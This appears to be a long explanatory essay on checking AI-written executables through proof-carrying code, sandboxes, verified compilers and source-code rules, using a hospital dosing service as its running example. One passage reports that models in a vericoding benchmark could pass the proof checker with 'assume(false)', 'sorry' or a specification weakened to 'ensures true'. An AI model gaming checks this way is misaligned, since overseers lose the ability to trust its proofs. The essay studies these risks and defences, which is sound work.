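Another bug made the checker accept certain steps without examining them. These made up 7.2% of the steps in a set of valid proofs, but tests with valid proofs did not expose the bug because such proofs pass whether or not their steps are checked. An evaluator who builds a checker should therefore test it mainly on proofs that ought to fail.

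Keel, the researchers' replacement, has a proof written in Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs. The proof shows that Keel accepts only valid proofs, makes no memory errors, and uses time and memory in proportion to the size of its input, so nobody can stall the kernel by submitting a huge proof. Keel rejected the forged proofs and was 1.3 times as fast overall as the checker it replaced. It still relies on the eBPF verifier to specify correctly what must be proved and on an ordinary C compiler to translate Keel.

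### Inside the sandbox and still wrong

Most of these checks do not test whether a program does what it is meant to do. Neither version of `max` reads or writes memory, so a condition generator with a memory-safety policy would produce the same trivially true statement for both, and one proof would work for either. The ward's dosing service could pass WebAssembly validation even if it gave wrong doses or contained the backdoor that sends out the whole patient file.

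The evaluator can limit the damage by giving the program less access. A WebAssembly program can affect the outside world only through functions that its host supplies. The hospital could supply one function that returns a single patient's weight and another that sends a single dose to the computer that asked for it, instead of opening the patient file to the service. The backdoor could then no longer send out the file in one reply, though it could still leak weights slowly by disguising them as doses. The second function could also refuse to send any dose above the permitted limit. Both functions would be short enough for the hospital's own engineers to write and read.

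None of this would stop the service from sending a dose that is too low. Silva and Pereira (2025), in *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers*, object that proof-carrying code does not address malicious behaviour such as Trojan horses. That objection holds for a policy that covers only memory, but a policy can also specify results. If it required `max` to return the larger signed number, nobody could produce a valid proof for the altered version. The producer would then have to prove that the program gives the right answers, which is usually easier for source code than for machine code.

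### Asking the model for source code and a proof

Several languages let programmers write a specification beside the code and check automatically that the two agree. Here is `max` in Dafny, one of the easiest to use:

```dafny
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= a && m >= b
{
  m := if a > b then a else b;
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification. Dafny turns the method into a logical statement, much as Necula and Lee's generator does, and passes it to a solver. For harder programs, the author has to add loop invariants and other hints. Verus works similarly for Rust programs. Lean usually requires a more detailed proof.

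*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested how well AI models could write such programs. Nine models had to write both code and proof for formal specifications, most of which needed fewer than 100 lines of code. The models usually had five attempts at each task and saw the error messages from the previous attempt.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
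|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The last column is more useful here than for audits, because an evaluator can give a task to all nine models and keep any answer that the checker accepts, without deciding which model to believe.

Dafny's integers have no size limit, which makes proofs easier, while Verus programs use Rust's fixed-size numbers and have to handle overflow. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that the models did worse in Lean because their training had concentrated on mathematical proofs, and because they got feedback five times, while a person writing Lean gets it constantly.

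These were 2025 models, and they were improving quickly. On an older test, in which the models only had to add proof hints to existing Dafny programs, the best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.1. The 2026 results vary with how much help the model gets. GPT-5.3-Codex, which could not run the proof checker, proved few of AWS's machine-code theorems. Keel's developers chose the design and the theorems themselves, and let Claude Code and Google's Gemini 4 Argon use Lean as they worked. Keel's two largest proofs came to about 65,000 lines.

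#### Proving too little

The specification in the Dafny example is too weak. It requires the result to be at least as large as both inputs, so this body also passes:

```dafny
m := (if a > b then a else b) + 1;
```

Dafny would correctly prove that this program meets its specification, even though it returns 8 when given 3 and 7. Adding `ensures m == a || m == b` to the specification rules this program out. The requirement "never reply with more than the permitted limit" for the ward's service has the same weakness, because a program that always replied with zero would satisfy it.

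Bursuc and colleagues found this problem when they inspected a sample of successful answers by hand. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that an AI model had translated badly from another language. So in roughly a quarter of the sample, the proof was valid but did not establish what the task's author had intended.

The models can also get past the checker more directly. In Dafny and Verus, `assume(false)` makes every later statement count as proved, and Lean accepts the word `sorry` in place of a missing proof. A model that can edit the specification could change it to `ensures true`, which every program satisfies. The researchers blocked all three automatically. But no script can reliably recognise a weak specification, because whether it is weak depends on what people want the program to do.

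One practical test of a specification is to ask a different model to write the most harmful program that still meets it. If the checker accepts a dosing service that gives every patient a dose of zero, the specification is missing a requirement. This test would also catch some specifications that seem complete but don't cover a failure nobody had considered, such as a missing patient weight.

### Getting from proved source to an executable

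The proved source must still be translated correctly into an executable. One solution is a compiler with its own correctness proof, such as CompCert, which Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed for most of C. In Leroy's 2009 tests, CompCert's output ran about 12% slower than GCC's at -O2, the usual optimisation level. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested several C compilers on randomly generated programs and found that every one mistranslated some of them. CompCert's errors were in parts that its proof did not cover, and they could find none in its next version.

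The proof stops at assembly, so an ordinary assembler and linker still produce the final file. It covers the compiler as its developers wrote it, so the guarantee fails, as Silva and Pereira point out, if somebody has tampered with the compiler's own executable. The proof for CakeML, a compiler for a language in the ML family, goes all the way to machine code. CakeML's developers also used the compiler to compile itself inside a proof checker, so the proof covers the resulting executable. An attack like Thompson's would have to get into the proof checker or the computer running it. But far fewer programmers know CakeML's language than know C, and CakeML programs are generally slower than C programs.

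The other approach is to check each translation. Alive2, which Nuno Lopes and colleagues published in 2021, takes the LLVM IR from before and after an optimisation and uses a solver to search for an input on which the new version does something the old one did not allow. It found 47 new bugs in LLVM. Developers can make the compiler as fast and complicated as they like, because nobody has to trust the optimisations that Alive2 has checked. But Alive2 examines only a limited number of iterations of each loop, and the solver sometimes runs out of time. It also does not check the final step from LLVM IR to machine code, though a related tool called arm-tv does this for AArch64.

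Silva and Pereira instead restrict the compiler to make matching easy. Their compiler, Charon, translates each source construct into a fixed pattern of instructions. A checker can then calculate one very large number from the source and another from the compiled code, and the two must be equal. This works for a small subset of C, but it allows little optimisation.

These tools don't yet work well with the proof languages. Dafny normally translates programs into languages such as C# and Go, and Verus relies on the ordinary Rust compiler. CakeML researchers have built a verified compiler from Dafny to machine code, but it covers only a small part of the language. Keel's developers instead wrote the checker in a small subset of C that they had defined inside Lean, proved that their definition agrees with CompCert's, and then printed the checker as ordinary C. They haven't proved the printer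 correct, but it is far smaller than a compiler.

### Comparing the routes

| Route | What the evaluator has to trust | What it can establish | Cost in speed | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-carrying code | policy, condition generator, proof checker | whatever the policy states | none after the check | research, with a proposal for Linux |
| Native Client | checker, processor and memory | the program stays in its sandbox | about 5% | once in Chrome, now discontinued |
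| WebAssembly | validator, compiler, host's functions | the program stays in its sandbox | about 50% in 2019 browser tests | in wide use |
| eBPF | verifier, compiler, kernel's functions | safe memory use, and the program finishes | small | in wide use, mostly for short programs |
| Proved source and a verified compiler | specification, proof tool, assembler and linker (for CompCert) | the specified behaviour | about 12% for CompCert in 2009 | compilers are mature, links to proof languages are not |
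| Proved source and checked translation | specification, proof tool, solver, any unchecked stage | the specified behaviour, within the check's limits | none | mainly used for finding compiler bugs |

An evaluator can combine these routes. The hospital could require a proof for the ward's dose calculation, which is short and has an exact definition, and run the whole program as WebAssembly with access only to the two functions described above. A mistake in the unproved code that handles requests could still interrupt the service or pass the wrong patient number to the calculation, but it could not open the patient file.

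## Whether readable source should be a condition of deployment

The ward's service could go into use even though nobody had read most of its code, because its dose calculation had been proved correct and everything else was confined to a sandbox. People disagree over whether customers and regulators should accept software on those terms. Some want readable source for everything, and others want evidence about the file that will run. A compromise would require readable source only for dangerous programs.

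### Reading the source or examining the file

Cardarella (2026), who leaves nearly all his programming to AI, gives one argument for requiring source in *It Has To Be Human Auditable*. He wants people to be the last line of defence, so that if a system fails and the AI can't fix it, a person can find out what went wrong and why. He imagines a programming language for models that is so compact it is cheap to use, but that no person could audit. He would give up the savings, and suggests that auditability should perhaps be a legal requirement.

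Maintenance is another reason to require readable source. *Beyond Code* (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of software researchers, warns that when a model generates a system, the reasons behind its design disappear, and later engineers may be unable to change it safely. This is the researchers' judgement, not a measurement. Their main remedies are models that produce formal proofs along with the code, and records of why each choice was made, rather than a rule requiring source.

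Those who prefer evidence about the executable start from the fact that source code never runs. Balakrishnan, Reps and colleagues (2005), in *WYSINWYX* (the title stands for "what you see is not what you execute"), point out that checking only the source can miss faults in the machine code. Here is a well-known example, from a program that has finished with a password:

```c
memset(password, 0, length);   // overwrite the password with zeros
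free(password);                // give the memory back
```

A reviewer would approve both lines. But the program never reads the zeros that the first line writes over the password, so an optimising compiler may remove that line and leave the password in memory. Anyone who examined the executable could see that the overwriting was missing.

Analysing the executable can also be more precise than analysing the source. C, for example, doesn't fix the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments, so someone analysing the source has to allow for every order, while someone analysing the executable only has to consider the one the compiler chose. Reps (2010) makes this general point and discloses a stake in a company that has licensed some of the technology.

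Some people would rely on specifications instead of reading the source. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a system in which a person writes the specification, an AI writes both the program and its proof, and a small checker accepts or rejects them. De Moura (2026) argues for something similar in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, though he has an interest in the answer because he created the Lean proof assistant. He wants the checker to be small enough to audit completely and to come from a different supplier than the AI.

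De Moura's own example still relies on readable code. An AI agent rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, as a readable Lean program, then proved that compressing and decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. That theorem would also hold if both functions returned their input unchanged. To know that the program compresses data in the zlib format, people also need the tests, which it passed, or the code.

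Dash (2026), in *Coding agents as the new compilers*, expects teams to write specifications and run tests without looking at the code, much as programmers now ignore assembly. He wants people to run some of the tests, with a named person accountable for them. This shows that somebody can be accountable without reading the code. But if the program fails, that person can withdraw it and apologise, yet may be unable to explain what happened.

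In an essay for MIT CSAIL, Nir Shavit points out that trust in code has never rested entirely on reading it. Managers already accept code largely because of their estimate of the programmer, and Shavit expects them to trust AI tools in the same way. But a hostile producer can prepare for a tool it knows about, as the audit figures showed.

#### A compromise that depends on one word

The compromise is to require source where failure would be grave or where no proof is available. Taken literally, this exempts almost nothing. A browser game would need source because it has no proof, and a proved encryption routine that protects bank payments would need it because failure would be grave. It would be more useful to require source only where failure would be grave and no proof rules that failure out.

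Even this version leaves out repair. A proof covers one file and one specification, and both may have to change if a hospital changes the permitted limit for a drug. Agents can now update proofs quickly, as they did for the xv6 kernel, but those agents had the kernel's source. Chacón Sartori showed that a model can make one-line changes to a tiny executable without source, but maintaining a medical device for ten years is much harder.

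### What existing rules require

Aviation has some of the most detailed rules. Authorities accept DO-178C, an industry standard, as a way to show that airborne software is safe. Manufacturers have to review the source code. At level A, which covers software whose failure could be catastrophic, they must also check whether a compiler, linker or other tool has added machine code that doesn't trace directly to the source. If so, they must show that the added code is correct.

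Rapita Systems, which sells this kind of checking, lists array-bounds checks and run-time library code among the things compilers usually add. A manufacturer can compile representative pieces of source and study what the compiler adds, or it can examine each finished program. Studying the compiler takes longer at first, but the results remain valid as long as the compiler, its settings and the permitted kinds of source stay the same. AdaCore's *Source Code to Object Code Traceability Study* is a study of this kind for one of the company's own compilers.

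An earlier version of the standard had a similar requirement, but manufacturers often misunderstood it. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), the revision made the requirement a listed objective and extended it from compilers to the other tools that produce the executable. Comparing source with an assembly listing is no longer enough, because the linker runs after the listing is produced. The NixOS attack through `strip` shows why the requirement should cover tools that run after the compiler.

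For the most critical software, aviation requires both source and evidence about the binary. If a model wrote the executable directly, none of its instructions would trace to source, so the extra check that now covers a few instruction sequences would have to cover the whole program.

Other safety regimes also assess more than the finished file. According to guidance on the website of ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, testing the final code is not enough for a safety assessment, because the quality of the specification, design and coding also matters. For industrial safety systems, manufacturers are expected to keep source modules under version control at every safety level, according to an assessment guide from the 61508 Association (2023).

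#### Voting and gambling machines

The federal Election Assistance Commission's *What is a trusted build and why is it used?* describes the "trusted build" that US voting systems go through. An accredited laboratory reviews the manufacturer's source and wipes a computer completely. It confirms by hash that the source is the version it reviewed, then builds the software on that computer. It installs the result on the voting equipment, records a hash of every file and tests the system. Election officials can later compare these hashes with those of the files on their own machines.

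The rule doesn't extend to ready-made software the laboratory installs, such as operating systems. The laboratory checks that these files match what their suppliers released, but it doesn't need their source. The current federal guidelines, VVSG 2.0, also require that a software fault not be able to change an election result undetectably. This safeguard doesn't depend on reading any code, and in practice it usually means keeping paper records that people can count.

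Gambling regulators have similar reasons to distrust manufacturers. Nevada requires manufacturers to submit a machine's executable software and the source code of programs written specifically for gambling machines. Reviewers can be dishonest too. In the 1990s Ronald Harris, who examined such software for Nevada's regulator, rigged slot machines to pay out when someone inserted coins in a particular sequence. An independent rebuild and a second reviewer offer some protection against this kind of fraud.

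#### European law and the GPL

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software and can connect to other devices or networks. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and most of their other duties begin on 11 December 2027. They will then have to assess risks, document the design, list the main software components and fix vulnerabilities during a support period, usually at least five years. The act doesn't explicitly require readable source, but a manufacturer without it may struggle to provide fixes for that long.

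The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring source, but it regulates AI systems, and a dose calculator that a model wrote is usually an ordinary program. Makers of high-risk AI systems must document how they designed, trained and tested them. Authorities can demand the source code if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. Many of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for most listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

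The definition of source as the preferred form for making modifications comes from the GPL, a common open-source licence. Anyone who distributes a covered executable must supply its source and the scripts needed to build and install it. The definition is effective against a company that keeps good source for itself and hands out a scrambled copy. It is much less effective when a model wrote the bytes directly, because the producer has no better version to withhold.

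#### Publishing the executable

Apple takes a different approach with Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too large for its phones and computers. It publishes the executable software of every production version so that outside researchers can inspect it, but it publishes the source code of only some components. A customer's device sends data only to a server that can prove cryptographically that it is running software listed in a public log.

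This makes it hard for Apple to run a special version for one customer without leaving evidence, and it means researchers can inspect the same file that runs. But someone still has to find any faults in the machine code. Apple also keeps the full source for its own engineers, so this is a good model for inspecting software without public source, but not for maintaining software that has no source.

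#### Proposals from 2026

Cardarella's suggestion is close to a rule about AI-written executables, though he was thinking mainly of obscure languages and doesn't believe the problem has arrived yet. Avni and Dolev (2026) propose that AI systems supply machine-checkable certificates of compliance instead of explanations for people to read. Their method needs rules written in a restricted formal logic, and they leave open whether those rules are the right ones. *A Proposal for Voluntary AI Disclosure in OCaml Code* would label AI-written code, which may help reviewers decide where to look but wouldn't make the code easier to read.

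### How to obey a source rule and reveal nothing

Suppose the hospital's contract says only that the supplier must provide source code. The supplier could run a decompiler on the executable and deliver the output, complete with placeholder names and mistakes. If the contract also says that the source must rebuild to the identical file, this C file would satisfy it for the `max` function:

```c
__asm__(".text\n"
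        ".global max\n"
        "max: .word 0x6b01001f, 0x1a81c000, 0xd65f03c0\n");
```

GCC on an AArch64 Linux machine compiles this C file to the same twelve bytes every time, but the file contains only the machine words that the evaluator already had.

A supplier could also move the real program into a data file. The source might be a short, clear interpreter that carries out instructions stored in a table of 50,000 numbers that a model wrote. Reviewers could then understand every line of C without knowing how the service calculates a dose.

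Even an honest supplier can make the rule ineffective by delivering more source than reviewers have time to read. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need more than 3,300 hours to read a million lines, or nearly two years of full-time work. Fable 5 wrote the 5,100-line kernel in 38 minutes, and reading it at that rate would take 17 hours, about 27 times as long.

In Slashdot's *Will AI Force Source Code to Evolve*, Stephen Cass of *IEEE Spectrum* asks whether models could go straight from a prompt to intermediate code, and concedes that this would have obvious downsides. Such code would be text that an ordinary compiler could turn into the deployed file, so it would count as source under a carelessly written rule.

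### What a useful rule would contain

These evasions suggest what the hospital should put in its contract. A better clause might be:

> The supplier must deliver all the source, data and build instructions needed to produce the installed file, and a laboratory chosen by the hospital must be able to reproduce that file exactly. A competent engineer who did not work on the program must be able to make a change chosen by the hospital, without help from the supplier or its AI model. A named person must have reviewed every part that can affect a dose, an alarm or a patient's record, and the other parts must be unable to interfere with the reviewed parts.

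The rebuilding requirement prevents the supplier from showing reviewers one program and installing another. British officials spent years trying to confirm that Huawei's equipment ran the source code they had reviewed, so the hospital should try the rebuild before signing. If the rebuilt file doesn't match the supplier's byte for byte, the hospital can test the laboratory's build and deploy that instead. For code that no compiler produced, a checked proof that the file is equivalent to a readable program can replace the rebuild.

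The change requirement addresses the C file full of machine words and the table of unexplained numbers, and it replaces an argument about whether code is "readable" with a practical test. The hospital could give an engineer two days to lower the limit for one drug, add a warning when a patient's weight is missing, rebuild the program and run the tests. The hospital should choose the changes after delivery so that the supplier can't prepare only for those.

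The engineer could use other AI tools for most of this work. But Cardarella worries about the day when the tools fail, so the engineer should also have to explain the change and make at least one part of it unaided. Access to the supplier's model shouldn't count, because the supplier or a government may withdraw it, as happened with Fable 5.

Reviewing just the important parts is reasonable only if the rest can't affect them. In an ordinary C program, a fault in the code that prints a log message can overwrite the dose, and a backdoor could be in that code too. The supplier therefore has to separate the parts, for example by running the logging code in a sandbox with no access to the dose calculation. Any code that can grant itself more access counts as important, as does the code that installs updates.

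This requirement also makes the work manageable. If 3,000 lines of a 100,000-line program can affect a patient, reading them at 300 lines an hour takes ten hours, while reading the whole program would take 333. Reviewers can then go more slowly, which matters because Burns and colleagues warn that people who review large amounts of AI-written code become tired and trust it too readily. They also warn that agents can write tests that run most of the code but confirm the wrong behaviour, so high test coverage can't replace this review.

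The clause doesn't mention who wrote the program. A rule only for AI-written code would reward suppliers for hiding their use of AI, which the hospital would have trouble proving. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024) similarly recommends evaluating all code for security before use, whoever wrote it.

### What the rule would cost

The speed lost by requiring readable source depends on how much of a program's running time the machine-written code accounts for. Suppose a model's machine code makes one routine 1.5 times as fast as a compiler's version. If the routine takes 5% of the program's time, the whole program becomes less than 2% faster, and a hospital would lose little by insisting on source. If it takes 80%, as a kernel for training AI models might, the whole program becomes about 36% faster. A company that spends millions on computing would then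 have good reason to seek an exemption for that routine and pay for a proof that it is correct.

Suppliers also worry about trade secrets. A laboratory can examine the source under a confidentiality agreement, as happens with voting machines, so suppliers don't have to publish it. Withholding the source also protects trade secrets less than it used to. FOSS Force's *AI Is Open Source's Big Moment* (2026) describes how Mark Russinovich of Microsoft gave an AI model machine code that he had published in a magazine in 1986. The model explained the program and found a subtle bug. That program was short, but GPT-6 Astra's results on SRE-Bench involved much longer ones. Popular AI concludes that companies can no longer rely on compiled files to hide how their software works.

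Source still reveals more than an executable does, including the reasons for a design and unfinished features, so a supplier may reasonably want to show it to as few people as possible. The same advances also weaken the hospital's case a little, since missing source matters less when a model can explain the executable, though somebody still has to check the explanation.

Old systems need different treatment. A hospital may depend on a device whose source was lost years ago, and a strict rule would leave patients worse off by forbidding the hospital to install a small patch for a known vulnerability. Voting systems raise the same problem. Hart InterCivic's *Integrating VVSG2.0 Protocols* (2026) explains that new certification applications must be for VVSG 2.0 systems, but the voting-machine company also offers states sample wording that would let existing systems receive upgrades under an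 earlier version of the guidelines. The hospital could require a review of every instruction the patch changes and set a date for replacing the device.

### A widget, a pump and a cipher

The positions lead to different decisions about programs that a model has written directly as machine code or WebAssembly.

| Program | Source always required | Evidence about the binary | Source if failure is grave and unproved |
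|---|---|---|---|
| Web page widget | refuse | accept in a sandbox | accept in a sandbox |
| Infusion pump | refuse | accept only with proofs covering doses, alarms and timing | refuse unless such proofs exist |
| Proved cryptographic routine | refuse | accept | accept |

#### The widget

Suppose a news site wants to add a small puzzle game that a model has written as WebAssembly. Requiring readable source would protect almost nobody, because the site can remove the game or ask for another if it breaks. The programs on llmtobinary are similar, since they run on a virtual chip in the visitor's browser.

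A news site can run a game without readable source, but it has to limit what the game can reach. Even a small program can do a great deal of harm on a payment page. In 2018 attackers altered a script on British Airways' website and collected customers' card details. The news site can load the game in a separate frame that can't read the surrounding page, and block the game's network connections. The game could still slow down the browser or display a fake login form, so the site also has reason to test it and keep it off pages where people expect to log in.

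#### The infusion pump

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's bloodstream at a set rate. The US Food and Drug Administration has described pumps with a fault called key bounce, in which the software registers one key press as two. A nurse who enters 10 may then get 100. A proof that the pump delivers the rate stored in memory would be correct but would not help the patient, because the stored rate is already wrong.

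A proof could rule out key bounce if the specification described how the keys behave electrically. The specification would also have to describe correctly how the motor, sensors, alarms and battery behave. Engineers learn about some of these behaviours only when pumps fail in use. They then need to trace the fault, correct it and explain the change to a regulator, perhaps years after the producer's model is no longer available.

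The hospital should therefore require source for the pump even if the supplier has proved the dose calculation. It should also require evidence about the executable, as aviation does at level A. A separate hardware limit on the flow rate would protect patients from mistakes that both checks missed. The Cyber Resilience Act won't settle whether source is required, because it excludes devices covered by the EU's medical device rules. In 2010 the FDA offered to examine pump makers' code before they applied for approval, but it couldn't usefully do this if the makers had only a model's machine code.

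#### The cryptographic routine

Suppose a model has written a fast routine for multiplying the large numbers used in secure connections. Its machine code is unreadable, but a small checker has verified a proof that it always gives the same answer as a slow, clear reference program of 50 lines. The routine protects payments and medical records, so a failure would be serious. Requiring a readable version of the fast code would still add very little, because reviewers can read the reference program, and the proof connects it to the executable.

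Repair is also easier than for the pump, because nobody needs to edit the fast routine. If the reference changes, the model can search for new machine code and the checker can examine the result. If the model is no longer available, engineers can compile the reference and accept slower connections until they find a replacement.

The evaluator should also require a proof that the routine's timing reveals no secrets. De Moura gives the example of an AI that rewrites an encryption library and adds a branch that depends on the secret key, creating a timing leak that no test of the library's output would catch.

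People also have to examine the mathematics in the reference. Dual EC, a random number generator, was part of a US government standard from 2006. Researchers showed in 2007 that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret that made the numbers predictable, and the US standards agency dropped it in 2014. A program proved to follow that standard exactly would still have had the weakness. Cryptographers found the weakness by studying the published method, which did not require any program's source.
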